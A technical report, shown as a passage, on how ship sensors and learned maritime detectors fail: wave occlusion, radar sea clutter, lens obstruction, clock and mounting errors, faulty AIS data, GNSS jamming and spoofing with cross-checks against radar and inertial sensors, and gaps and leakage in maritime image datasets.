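A ship's camera views the water at a very shallow angle, so a wave can easily block its view. Suppose the waves are 3 m high from trough to crest and 80 m long, and a small boat whose top is 1 m above the water sits in a trough. The next crest towards the ship is 40 m away and 2 m higher than the top of the boat. If the camera is 15 m above mean sea level, that crest hides the boat whenever it is more than about 310 m from the camera. Waves of this length pass about every 7 seconds, so the boat repeatedly disappears and returns. A tracker that deletes a target after a second or two without a detection would repeatedly lose the boat and have to start tracking it again.

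Breaking waves also produce false targets. *Background Subtraction in Real Applications* (2019) describes a test of 34 older programs that find objects by comparing each video frame with the usual background. On maritime video, the programs either reported patches of water as objects or missed real objects when they filtered out the water.

Neural networks still miss obstacles and report ones that aren't there. *LaRS* (2023), a benchmark from the University of Ljubljana with about 4,000 labelled images of lakes, rivers and seas, scored 19 networks on outlining obstacles. The best found 80% of the movable obstacles, and 68% of the obstacles it reported were real. In a related test, networks often labelled small objects such as buoys and swimmers as water. Labelling water as an obstacle might make an uncrewed boat stop repeatedly.

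Detection scores also appear to fall as the sea gets rougher. In *SafeSea*, Tran, Shipard and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to turn the calm water in 300 drone images of boats into rougher seas. A YOLOv5 detector trained on calm seas scored steadily lower from sea state 1 (gentle ripples) to sea state 4 (moderate waves). The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the generator sometimes damaged the boats too. An edited image stayed in the set if at least one boat survived, so a boat the generator had erased could count as a miss. The program that sorted the images by sea state was also right only 71% of the time on its own test images.

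### Sea clutter and the filters that remove it

Sea clutter is the part of a radar signal that waves reflect. A boat's echo competes with the reflection from all the water in the same radar cell, the smallest patch that the radar can separate from its surroundings. If a radar resolves 15 m in distance and 1° in angle, a cell one nautical mile away covers 15 × 32 = 480 m² of sea. The usual measure of contrast is the signal-to-clutter ratio,

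SCR = 10·log₁₀(σ_t/σ_c) decibels (dB),

where σ_t and σ_c describe how strongly the target and the water reflect. As an invented example, let a small boat have σ_t = 1 m² and the water in its cell σ_c = 0.24 m². The ratio is about 6 dB. If a rougher sea reflects four times as much, it falls to almost zero, and the boat's echo is no stronger than the water's. Some fast craft reflect especially weakly because they are small, streamlined or non-metallic, as *Analysis of Small Sea-Surface Targets Detection Performance According to Airborne Radar Parameters* points out.

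A radar detector reports a target when the echo exceeds a threshold T. In the simplest statistical model, the chance that clutter alone exceeds T is exp(−T/m), where m is the average clutter power. Setting T = 9.2m keeps that chance at about 1 in 10,000, which gives about 10 false echoes in a picture of 100,000 cells. If m doubles and T stays the same, the chance rises to exp(−4.6), or about 1 in 100, and the picture contains about 1,000 false echoes. Doubling T brings the number back to about 10, but a boat now needs an echo twice as strong to appear.

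Real clutter is worse than this model because it contains sudden spikes. In *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter*, Bai, Tang and Xu (2026) trained a network on recordings without targets and designed the training so that a few spikes would not dominate it. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of a separate set of clutter samples exceeded it. On a new recording, the false alarm rate stayed near 1%, and the network found more weak targets than three other methods. However, the file names suggest that the two recordings were made less than a minute apart, so the test shows little about whether a threshold set in one sea state would work in another.

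Ship radars also have a sea clutter control, which reduces the receiver's sensitivity to echoes from near the ship, where clutter from waves is strongest. Yachting World's *What are the chances of a yacht being spotted on radar?* explains that high antennas tend to worsen clutter close to the ship, and that fibreglass is more or less invisible to radar. The control can therefore remove a yacht's weak echo along with the clutter.

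Filtering of radar clutter may have contributed to the loss of the yacht Ouzo in 2006. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) concluded that the ferry Pride of Bilbao had hit the yacht or passed close enough to swamp or capsize her. Ouzo carried a radar reflector but did not show on the ferry's radars. According to Soundings' *An exhaustive probe of the tragedy has valuable tips for boaters*, the radar was on its 12-mile range with automatic clutter control, which made an echo from the yacht less likely to appear. No learned model was involved, but a model that receives the radar picture after such filtering can't recover an echo the filter has removed, and echoes from similar boats may also be missing from its training data.

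Filters that use the motion of radar echoes as well as their strength can do better than filters that use strength alone. Ocean waves of a given length travel at a predictable speed, so software can remove echoes that move like waves and keep the others. In *Sea Clutter Suppression and Target Detection Algorithm of Marine Radar Image Sequence*, a filter based on this principle raised the probability of detection by an average of 8% in low seas, 26% in medium seas and 37% in high seas, across 300 sets of real radar data.

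### Trained radar detectors in rough seas

Huang, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *Radar Target Detection Based on Linear Fusion of Two Features*, tested a detector that combines how steadily an echo's phase changes with how concentrated its frequencies are. The detector uses recordings without targets to learn how much weight to give each feature, so it is a much simpler learned model than a neural network. On a real recording of a buoy in roughly sea state 5, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it raised the probability of detection by 24.6% compared with a conventional method that adds up the energy of successive echoes. Because the recording covers only one sea state, this result can't show how detection changes as the waves grow.

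The neural network in *A Network Model for Detecting Marine Floating Weak Targets* detected 97%, 92% and 100% of targets in three real recordings from different sea states, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. A higher signal-to-clutter ratio did not always improve detection. The floating target moved much like the waves around it, which makes the two harder to separate by the frequency of their echoes. A single sea-state number is therefore not enough to fully predict how a detector will perform.

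A detector's confidence can also stay high as its performance falls. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used 71 recordings from the coast at Yantai, China, in sea states 2 to 5. They trained each of eight neural networks on part of one 65-second recording and tested it on the other 70. A network with an average confidence of 90% should be right about 90% of the time. For the basic task of telling targets from clutter, the error rate implied by average confidence differed from the true rate by an average of 32 percentage points, weighting low and high true error rates equally. The estimates were usually too optimistic, especially when the network was performing badly. Networks trained on more varied seas would probably do better, but on these results, confidence alone is a poor sign that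 a radar detector still works.

### Dirt, salt and spray on the lens

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied what happens when something close to a camera covers part of the view. Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*, used daylight images from two fixed views of a harbour lock in Bremerhaven. They trained a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, to recognise seven classes of ship. They then drew an artificial patch over part of each of the 672 ships in a set of 200 images.

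The patches covered 20% to 90% of each ship's rectangle, starting from its left, right, top, bottom or centre. They had a blurred texture and came in five shades, from nearly black to bright grey. The detector processed 176 versions of each image, including the clean one. A detection counted as correct if its centre fell inside the true rectangle and its class was right. The usual overlap test would have been unfair because a detector often draws its rectangle around only the visible part of a ship.

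Costa de Oliveira and colleagues combined precision P and recall R into the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Averaged over all ships, the F1 score fell almost linearly from about 0.9 without a patch to about 0.1 at the heaviest obstruction. The score for cargo ships, however, stayed near 0.5 between 40% and 90% obstruction, and the researchers could not explain why.

False detections and wrong classes were most common when the patches covered about half of each ship. With larger patches, the detector increasingly missed ships entirely. At around 60% obstruction, correct detections had confidence scores similar to those of wrongly classified ships in clean images, so a cut-off chosen on clean images would discard many correct detections.

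These percentages measure how much of each ship is covered, not how much of the lens. A real smear stays in one place on the lens, so it may hide one distant ship completely and leave the others fully visible. When the vessel carrying the camera pitches, a ship in view may also move in and out of the smear several times a minute. The study gives a good idea of how a detector fails when a ship is partly covered, but not of how often dirt would cause a miss during a voyage.

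Unlike an opaque patch, a water droplet on the lens bends light and distorts whatever lies behind it. Dried seawater leaves salt crystals that scatter sunlight across the image and reduce contrast for near and distant objects alike, whereas haze mainly affects distant ones. *MVTD* (2025), a dataset for testing ship trackers, includes videos from an uncrewed boat with lens splashes, motion blur and vibration, so several of these problems can affect the same image.

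Dirty lenses matter in real images too. In LaRS, the networks did worst in scenes with rain, dirty lenses, or plants and debris, and best in scenes with sun glitter, fog and wakes. People labelled the images by hand and could not mark a boat that fog had completely hidden, so the score would not count it as a miss. The good result in fog therefore does not contradict the losses in simulated haze. The same applies to a boat hidden behind a salt stain, so dirty lenses may do more harm than the benchmark measures.

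### Loose mountings, late clocks and frozen readings

A loose mounting can cause the same range errors as pitching, but the error persists from one wave to the next. If a bracket sags by 0.2°, the camera points lower and everything appears higher in the image. For the camera in the earlier example, a boat at 1,000 m would then appear to be about 1,300 m away. Software that relies on the original mounting angle will make this error. Measuring angles from the visible horizon avoids it, because the horizon shifts by the same amount, but in fog there may be no visible horizon. If the camera twists sideways by 1°, a boat 3 nautical miles away appears 97 m from its true position, which is enough for the software to match it to the wrong radar echo if another boat is close by.

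Sensor clocks can also drift out of sync. A ship at 20 knots travels about 10 m each second, so a one-second offset between two sensors misplaces it by that distance. This hardly matters in open water, but during docking it could cause a collision with the quay.

A constant timestamp offset leaves the ship's calculated speed correct, but a varying one does not. Suppose a ship travelling at 20 knots sends two position reports 2 seconds apart, covering 20.6 m between them. If the second report is timestamped one second early, the interval appears to be 1 second and the calculated speed is 40 knots. If it is timestamped one second late, the calculated speed is 13 knots. A model that predicts the ship's path from these reports would receive data showing a sudden acceleration or braking that never happened.

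Small delays also matter when the observing ship turns or pitches. *ATRON* describes a small uncrewed boat that collects floating litter and whose software takes about 0.13 seconds per image to locate an object. If the boat turns at 0.3 radians per second, this delay misplaces an object 10 m away by about 0.45 m. Vibration from the boat's thrusters adds noise because the camera mount has no damping. On the pitching ship in the earlier example, a delay of 0.1 seconds between camera and motion sensor gives an angle error of up to 0.39°. A boat at 500 m could then seem to be anywhere between about 410 m and 650 m away, even though both instruments are accurate. For sonar on a moving boat, *Research on Underwater Scene Reconstruction for Mobile Platforms* reduces this error by calculating the boat's position and tilt when each pulse leaves and when it returns.

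A frozen value occurs when a failed sensor or connection keeps delivering its last reading. Exact repetition suggests a fault in a noisy signal, but a temperature rounded to whole degrees may stay the same for an hour on a healthy engine. Camera images can also freeze. If the last image shows an empty sea, a detector that examines one frame at a time will keep correctly finding no vessels in that image, whatever is now in front of the camera.

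### Why wrong output can look plausible

A learned model's output keeps its usual form even when a sensor fails. For example, many classifiers scale their scores into probabilities that add up to one, even if the image shows nothing they were trained to recognise.

Small faults are also difficult because the images they produce can look normal. When a bracket sags by 0.2°, the boat at 1,000 m appears where a boat at 1,300 m should. The model has probably seen many boats in that part of the image, so a check for unfamiliar inputs may find nothing wrong. Only another source of information, such as radar or the horizon, can reveal the error. Korupoju similarly notes that in maintenance, mechanical defects tend to be obvious, while data usually degrade gradually.

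Sensor drift can hide a mechanical fault. In a hypothetical engine monitor, the model predicts an exhaust temperature of 380 °C at the current load and raises an alarm if the reading is more than 30 °C higher. The sensor drifts downwards by 1 °C a week, so after 40 weeks it reads 40 °C too low. A fouled turbocharger then raises the real temperature to 430 °C, but the sensor shows 390 °C, only 10 °C above the prediction, and no alarm sounds. If the sensor had drifted upwards instead, false alarms would probably have led the crew to check it.

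Regular retraining on recent readings would adjust the prediction to the drifting sensor, but it could also make the model treat equally slow turbocharger fouling as normal. An engineer can tell drift from fouling by checking the sensor against a calibrated thermometer.

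## Errors in satellite positions and in the data ships broadcast

A ship usually takes its own position from GNSS, and the positions it receives by AIS come from other ships' GNSS receivers. One faulty receiver can therefore misplace a ship both on its own chart and on the displays of ships nearby. AIS data also have more ordinary defects, such as an outdated destination or a message lost to interference from another transmission.

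### How a ship produces an AIS message

An AIS transponder collects readings from the ship's instruments, adds details that people have typed in, and broadcasts the result by VHF radio.

| Field | Usual source | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and course over the ground | GNSS receiver | Interference, failed antenna |
| Heading | Gyrocompass | Misalignment, missing connection |
| Rate of turn | Turn-rate sensor | Sensor absent or frozen |
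| Identity number, name, ship type, length and width | Technician, at installation | Typing error, number reused by another ship |
| Destination, arrival time, draught, status (such as "at anchor") | Crew, during the voyage | Left blank or out of date |

Manually entered AIS fields are often missing or inaccurate. Lloyd's List Intelligence reports in *Don’t let incomplete AIS data cause setbacks for your shipping operations* that 36% of AIS messages lack an arrival time, and that 27% of the ships that give one do not arrive within 24 hours of it. *WAY* (2025), which predicts ships' destinations, cites an earlier finding that one message in 14 had a missing or incorrect identification.

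A wrong length can be dangerous even when the position is right. Spire's *Maritime AIS* quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board on a collision between two river tows. One was 514 feet (157 m) long but broadcast a length of 69 feet (21 m), and the other was 1,600 feet (488 m) long but broadcast 200 feet (61 m). The board blamed the inaccurate AIS data and insufficient radio communication. Software that relied on those lengths would have left far too little room between the tows.

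### Lost messages and measured error rates

All ships in an area share two radio channels, each divided into 2,250 time slots a minute. A transponder picks free slots and announces which ones it will use next. A large ship on a steady course at 14 to 23 knots reports every 6 seconds, so it needs ten slots a minute, and 450 such ships would fill all 4,500. When slots run short, transponders reuse those of the most distant ships, which protects reports from nearby ships. But two ships that cannot receive each other's signals may pick the same slot, and a receiver between them can lose both messages. Many small-craft transponders send only when they find a free slot, so they tend to be the first to stop reporting.

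Korupoju lists incomplete AIS data in congested waters as a routine condition but gives no loss rate. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. More than 92% of the gaps between a vessel's messages were shorter than seven minutes. The data came from satellites and shore stations, so a ship a few miles away may have received some of the missing messages.

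Raymaker and colleagues also predicted each vessel's next position by assuming it kept its speed and heading. About 98.5% of the reported positions were within 5 km of the prediction, but 36.1% of vessels had at least one position more than 5 km off, and 9.2% had one more than 50 km off. These figures don't count errors of a few hundred metres, which are enough to cause a collision.

Developers usually clean such data before training a model. *Protocol before progress* (2026), which tests predictors of ship movements, started with 652 million position reports from one month and kept 180 million. Cleaning commonly thins out frequent reports as well as removing bad ones, so the discarded 72% is not an error rate. The US ocean agency NOAA thins its records to one report a minute and fills in missing ship types and dimensions from coast guard files (NOAA, *AIS Vessel Tracks 2025*). Cleaned training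 data may contain none of the gaps, jumps and blank fields found in the data a model receives aboard a ship.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position and the ship's AIS reports may stop. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, from which the receiver calculates a false position. Ramsey Faragher, director of the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that the two often occur together. Jamming makes the receiver lose the true signals, and when the receiver searches for new ones, it locks onto the stronger counterfeits.

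Interference grew sharply in the Persian Gulf in 2025 and 2026. The tracking company Windward counted an average of 970 affected ships a day there in mid-June 2025, according to Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz*. Windward counted more than 1,100 on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026). Lloyd's List Intelligence counted fewer, 655 between that day and 3 March, in 1,735 events that typically lasted three to four hours. Worldwide, Windward counted 124,235 affected vessels in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*.

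The gap between 1,100 and 655 shows how much these counts depend on method. Raymaker and colleagues found a larger gap in the Gulf of Mexico, where they counted 13 affected vessels at the monthly peak under a strict definition of an anomaly and 1,196 under a loose one. Worldwide, they found 31 zones where many vessels showed impossible movements at the same time, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

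Governments also treat interference as a safety problem. In January 2026, Iceland and 13 other European countries wrote to the shipping community about it, according to Iceland's Ministry of Infrastructure (*Letter to International Maritime Community on the safety and security risks*, 2026). Interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an hour on 29 January 2026 when at least seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach broadcast sudden jumps in position. According to the minutes of the local harbour safety committee, the likely cause was GPS testing.

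### A grounding and a near miss

Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference. The best-known grounding that year was the container ship MSC Antonia's, in the Red Sea in May. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that tracking companies pointed to probable spoofing or jamming as a contributing factor. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships' reported positions had jumped onto false straight tracks in the same area in January, at a latitude that matched the Antonia's false track to the fifth decimal place. The match is good evidence that the interference was real and had recurred for months. It does not establish why the ship grounded, because AIS records do not show what else the crew checked.

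The bulk carrier Rosco Poplar nearly hit a reef off Queensland, Australia, on 4 May 2022, after one of its three GPS units began to give false positions. According to *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), a selector switch sent that unit's data to both electronic charts, both radars and the AIS transponder. The pilot's portable display showed the same false position because he had not set it up to work independently.

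The error reached 0.54 nautical miles by 0252 and 0.92 by 0311. Because of it, the ship appeared to be on its planned track while it was heading for Bond Reef. At 0301 the second mate checked the position against a lighthouse, but he or she took the lighthouse's distance and bearing from the electronic chart, which already contained the error, so the check agreed perfectly. At 0311 the pilot noticed that a navigation light showed red, the colour for unsafe water, and changed course. The ship passed less than 200 m from the reef, whereas the normal distance is about 1,500 m.

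No alarm sounded until the GPS position disappeared, a minute after the pilot's order. Ships' GPS data include a figure for expected accuracy, and this figure had varied between 1 and 7 earlier in the voyage. At 0217 it changed to 1, which indicates a good position, and stayed there for almost 55 minutes. A simple check for frozen values might have caught the fault.

The manufacturer considered an antenna failure the likely cause. The ATSB could not confirm this because technicians had replaced the units before investigators came aboard. It also could not determine why the unit failed to detect its own error. No other vessel in the area reported a GPS problem, which makes interference unlikely. No learned model was involved, but one connected to the same switch would have received the same false position.

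### How a false position passes through a learned system

Suppose the ship from the first section, heading north at 10 knots, has a GNSS position 0.3 nautical miles west of its true position. The fishing boat is still 3 miles ahead and half a mile to the right, moving west at 2 knots, and its AIS position is correct.

An error in a ship's satellite position first misaligns the chart with the sensor data. Some systems use the chart to remove radar echoes from land, so that the tracker does not treat the shore as traffic. If the chart is 0.3 miles out of place, the software may delete the echo of a boat near the coast and track a piece of shoreline as a vessel.

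The error then affects the match between AIS and radar. The ship calculates where the boat is by subtracting its own position from the boat's, so the boat appears 0.8 miles to the right instead of 0.5. Radar measures distance and bearing directly and still gives 0.5. If the software is set up for errors of about 100 m, the 556 m discrepancy is too large for a match, and the software treats one boat as two objects. If the software allows a match, the fused position lies somewhere between the AIS and radar positions.

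If the collision calculation uses the AIS position, it gives a closest approach of about 360 m, twice the true 180 m. It also shows the boat staying on the right and crossing behind, when the boat actually crosses ahead and passes to the left. A left turn would therefore seem to widen the gap but would take the ship towards the boat.

Learned predictors can add their own errors because they have learned which routes ships take from each place. *Protocol before progress* notes that in narrow straits a vessel's next hour depends strongly on the channel it occupies, not just its heading. A false position in the neighbouring channel could therefore produce a confident forecast of the wrong route. Short-term errors also matter, because if one of two reports 10 seconds apart is off by 50 m, the speed calculated from them can be off by 5 m/s, and a straight-line forecast for ten minutes later by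 3 km.

*CmIVTP* (2026) tested predictors with complete AIS data and with AIS data missing. Without AIS, the models that relied on a single source produced tracks that diverged from the true path, fluctuated or lagged behind it. A model that also used CCTV images stayed close to the true path in both cases. The paper compares plotted tracks from the two situations, which illustrate the failure but don't measure its average size. Missing data is also easier to handle than a spoofed position, because software can detect a gap, while a spoofed position arrives on time and in the right format.

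*Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) reports that correcting errors in AIS data significantly improved the quality of a classification model's conclusions. A more useful experiment for a ship would shift the GNSS position by known amounts, such as 100 m, 500 m and 1 km, and measure how far each shift moves the predicted tracks.

### Limits on speed, turning and position

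The simplest checks reject movements that a ship cannot make. A ship that moves 1 km in 10 seconds would be travelling at 194 knots. A 90° change of heading in the same time implies a turn of 9° a second, whereas a large ship rarely turns faster than about 1° a second.

Raymaker and colleagues flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and positions more than 5 km from the predicted path. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the points in a 30-minute window failed one of these tests. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels. These strict criteria suit a worldwide count, but a ship in traffic can't wait half an hour to detect an error or ignore one of 4 km, which the predicted-path test would miss.

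A single speed limit for all ships also misses many errors. During the California event, a container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, which any limit would catch, but a tanker's only exceeded 30 knots. That is impossible for a tanker, but a 60-knot limit would accept it, so the limit should depend on the type of ship. In May 2026, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi with reported speeds of nearly 50 knots but no change in position, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). A 60-knot limit would accept those speeds too. Comparing reported speed with the change in position would catch the errors, as would checking the positions against a chart.

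Checks for jumps in position can also reject correct data. The Rosco Poplar's false position drifted away from the true one at about 1.2 knots, too slowly to look impossible. When the correct position returned after a 36-second break, it was 1,704 m from the last false one, which implies a speed of roughly 90 knots. A filter that discards impossible jumps would have accepted the false positions for almost an hour and then rejected the true one. Restarting the filter after every break would not solve this, because spoofing often follows a break caused by jamming.

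### Comparing AIS with radar

Radar offers a stronger check because it measures the distance and bearing of other ships without using their broadcasts. Korupoju recommends this kind of comparison. In *The navigation problem sensor fusion has to solve*, Dagdilelis similarly proposes looking for disagreement among instruments instead of trying to recognise an attack on each one.

Suppose a ship is heading north and its radar shows another ship dead ahead at 4.00 nautical miles. The first ship's GNSS position is half a mile too far west, so the other ship's AIS position appears half a mile to the right. The expected bearing and range are then

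arctan(0.5/4) ≈ 7.1° and √(4² + 0.5²) ≈ 4.03 nautical miles.

The two sources agree on range to within 60 m but differ by 7.1° in bearing, or 926 m sideways. The software must compare this difference with the typical measurement errors. A 1° error in radar bearing is 129 m at this distance, and the two GNSS positions have errors of about 10 m each, so the combined error is √(129² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 130 m. With an alarm limit of three times that, or 390 m, the 926 m difference sets off the alarm.

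Comparing several ships' AIS positions with their radar echoes helps to locate the fault. If the ship's own position is wrong, every AIS position differs from its echo by the same distance in the same direction. If only one other ship broadcasts a false position, only that ship's AIS position and echo disagree. A compass error also separates every AIS position from its echo, but the sideways difference grows with range.

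When spoofing affects a whole area, the other ships' positions are also wrong, and this pattern no longer appears. A single transmitter usually makes all the receivers it captures calculate nearly the same position, so the ships' AIS symbols cluster in one place while the radar shows the ships miles apart. The software can then compare the radar with fixed objects on the chart, such as beacons and coastlines. The ATSB reconstructed the Rosco Poplar's true track this way.

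Slow spoofing delays the alarm. If the false position drifts at 1.2 knots, as the Rosco Poplar's did, it takes about 10 minutes to reach the 390 m limit. When the other ship is 12 miles away, the limit rises to about 1,160 m and the delay to about 31 minutes. On the Rosco Poplar, the AIS position of a ship ahead had visibly separated from its radar echo by 0235, 36 minutes before the pilot noticed the red light.

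Automatic calibration can keep the alarm from sounding. For example, the software may treat any steady difference between AIS and radar as the result of a misaligned antenna, and subtract the average difference over the last five minutes. That average lags 2.5 minutes behind the drift, so the remaining difference stays at about 93 m however far the false position has moved. Limiting the total correction would prevent this.

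The comparison only works for vessels that broadcast AIS. Many small boats have no transponder, and Hunt reports that some tankers stopped broadcasting during the interference in the Gulf. An echo without a matching AIS signal is therefore not evidence of a fault.

A vessel without AIS can also hide an error in another ship's position. In the worked example, suppose a fishing boat without AIS is 4 miles ahead and 0.45 miles to the right. The large ship's AIS position, displaced half a mile to the right, lies 93 m from the fishing boat's echo. If the two vessels have similar speeds and courses, the software gives the large ship's name to the fishing boat and the check passes. The large ship's echo is left unmatched and looks like that of a small boat without AIS. A camera could expose the mistake by showing which of the two vessels is large.

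### Comparing GNSS with inertial sensors

Inertial sensors measure a ship's acceleration and rotation without radio signals. Software adds up the accelerations to get the change in speed, and the speeds to get the change in position. It can then compare this change with the change in the GNSS position. The software can detect a sudden 1 km jump in the GNSS position immediately, because the inertial sensors recorded no matching acceleration.

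The weakness is that small errors add up. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after a short time t is roughly

½bt².

With b = 0.001 m/s², the error is about 2 m after one minute and 180 m after ten, so the comparison is most useful over short periods. A patient spoofer can exploit this. If the false drift rises steadily from zero to 1.2 knots over 20 minutes, its acceleration is only about 0.0005 m/s², half the sensor's error, but the GNSS position is wrong by about 370 m at the end. Many systems also use GNSS to estimate and correct the accelerometer's error, so they may treat the false acceleration as part of that error and adjust the inertial position to match the spoofed one.

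A speed log measures a ship's speed through the water. It avoids the error that builds up when position is calculated from acceleration, but it cannot distinguish a false drift in the reported position from a real current. Tidal streams near Bond Reef can exceed 5 knots, so an unexplained drift of 1.2 knots would have looked normal.

Some of these instruments also depend on GNSS in less obvious ways. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) notes that GPS synchronises ships' clocks and helps regulate radar equipment. Before relying on a comparison, an engineer should disconnect GNSS and see which other readings change.

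## Gaps in training images and the shortcuts they teach

Gaps in a model's training images exist before the ship sails, unlike radar, AIS and satellite errors, which reach the model during a voyage. A detector may miss a vessel because its training set had too few similar ones, or because it learned to detect something that usually appears with vessels rather than the vessels themselves.

### What the image datasets contain

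Many widely used datasets come from a single area or from a viewpoint unlike that of a ship's bridge. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016) introduced the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD), with 32 videos from the shore and 4 from a moving vessel. The vessel videos supplied 1,196 of the 17,450 frames, or 7%. Shao, Wu and colleagues took all the images in *SeaShips* (2018) from coastal surveillance cameras. Varga, Kiefer and colleagues collected the images in *SeaDronesSee* (2021) with drones flying at 5 to 260 m, because they wanted to help rescuers find people in the water.

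Newer datasets are larger. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 100,000 images, collected over three months from a 35 m supply vessel near Zhoushan, China. *KOLOMVERSE* (2022) has more than two million images from Korea. *Sea Situational Awareness (SeaSAw) Dataset* (Kaur, 2022) describes 1.9 million images from six vessels in the United States and Europe, but the dataset is not public (Mohammad and Younis, *SEALECT*, 2026).

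The table compares six public datasets. "Small" means an object covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, and a dash means no share is available.

| Dataset | Place and viewpoint | Images | Small objects | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | Singapore, mostly from shore | 20,367 | 10.1% | Rectangles, 10 classes |
| SeaShips, public part | Coastal surveillance cameras | 7,000 | 0.2% | Rectangles, 6 ship types |
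| SeaDronesSee, version 2 | Drones over open water | 14,227 | – | Rectangles, 5 classes including swimmers |
| LaRS | Boats on lakes, rivers and seas in many countries | 4,006 | – | Outlines, 8 obstacle classes, 19 scene attributes |
| KOLOMVERSE | Korean waters | 2,151,470 | – | Rectangles, 5 classes |
| WUTDet | Zhoushan, from one vessel | 100,576 | 34.8% | Rectangles, 1 class |

The share of small objects matters because most vessels look small when there is still plenty of time to avoid them. In images from a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, a fishing boat 20 m long and 5 m high, seen from the side, counts as small beyond about 520 m, and a ship 200 m long and 40 m high counts as small beyond about 2.5 nautical miles. The public part of SeaShips has only 15 small objects among 9,221, so a detector trained on it has hardly any examples of distant ships. Li (2024), in *Spotlight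 on Small scale Ship Detection Empowering YOLO with Advanced Techniques*, found that a model trained on SeaShips performed poorly on small objects, and also at dusk and in fog.

Small vessels remain hard to detect even with many training examples. Liang and colleagues scored detectors by average precision (AP) from 0 to 100, averaged over required overlaps of 0.5 to 0.95 between predicted and actual boxes, which is stricter than mAP50. Their best detector scored 88.4 on large ships and 56.7 on small ones. Part of this gap comes from shrinking images to save computing time. One network scored 3.7 on small ships with images of 640 × 640 pixels and 34.5 with images of 1,333 × 800.

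Images of bad weather and darkness are much rarer than images of clear days. WUTDet's validation and test sets together have 20,115 images, of which 3,380 show fog, 900 glare, 694 rain and 578 low light. These counts do not cover sea state, although LaRS labels how rough the water is. The thermal images in the 2026 competition were meant for night and poor visibility, but Kiefer and colleagues had only 704 of them for training.

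A large number of fog images does not guarantee a realistic test in fog. Every detector that Liang and colleagues tested scored higher in fog than in normal scenes, with the best scoring 72.9 against 71.9, although they write that fog lowered every detector's performance. How the team selected images probably explains much of this. They discarded images with no visible ship or with severe blur, which would remove the densest fog and the worst effects of a pitching camera. As in LaRS, annotators also could not label ships hidden by fog. The foggy images have an average of 2.9 labelled ships each, against 4.0 in normal scenes.

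Discarding every image without a ship causes another gap. A vessel in the open ocean may film empty water for hours, and a test set without such scenes can't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm there.

### Near-identical frames and leaked test images

Most of these images come from video, and consecutive frames are nearly the same. At 25 frames a second, a ship travelling at 10 knots moves about 20 cm between frames, so a thousand such frames show the same ship in the same light against the same background.

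Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a sample is worth with

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between results on frames from the same video. The first release of SMD had 17,450 frames in 36 videos, or about 485 per video. If ρ is 0.5 (an assumed value), the frames are worth only about 72 independent images. Suppose a test with one vessel per frame gives a recall of 90%. With 17,450 independent frames, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. With 72, it is about 7 points.

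Near-duplicates do more damage when a developer divides frames at random into training and test sets. If 80% of frames go into training, a test frame from the middle of a video has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. This overlap, which engineers call leakage, can let the detector score well by recognising a particular ship and background that it has effectively seen before.

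Keeping fewer video frames reduces leakage between sets but may not remove it. WUTDet keeps one frame every 1 to 5 seconds, during which a ship at 10 knots travels 5 to 26 m. Liang and colleagues also removed very similar images and balanced the conditions across the three sets. They do not mention keeping all the frames of a video in the same set, so some leakage may have raised their scores.

Tests in related fields suggest that the effect can be large. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that a detector found 32.7% of people with one dataset's published split, but 12.3% when whole blocks of related frames were kept out of training. According to the study, this comparison does not measure leakage alone. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) reports a similar fall for a model that used radio signals to tell two types of drone apart. Its F1 score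 was 0.74 with a random split, but 0.46 on entirely new recordings, which is no better than chance. The dataset had only four recordings of each drone, and leakage inflates scores most when there are few recordings.

The basic remedy is to divide the data by recording. The LaRS team put all the frames from each video sequence into one set, then looked for a division that kept reflections and scene types similar across the sets. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) applies the same rule to a marina, where 220 images came from 182 recordings. Two recordings of the same quay can still put the same moored yacht in different sets, so dividing by voyage or location is stricter.

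A buyer can also test an existing split for leakage. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes a method in which the tester deliberately adds some of the test images to the training set and retrains the model. On a clean split of road images, adding 10% to 20% of the test images raised the scores sharply. On a split that already leaked, the scores never rose by more than 5%. A small rise is therefore a warning sign, though a model that already scores close to perfect would also have little room to improve.

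### Label errors and missed small objects

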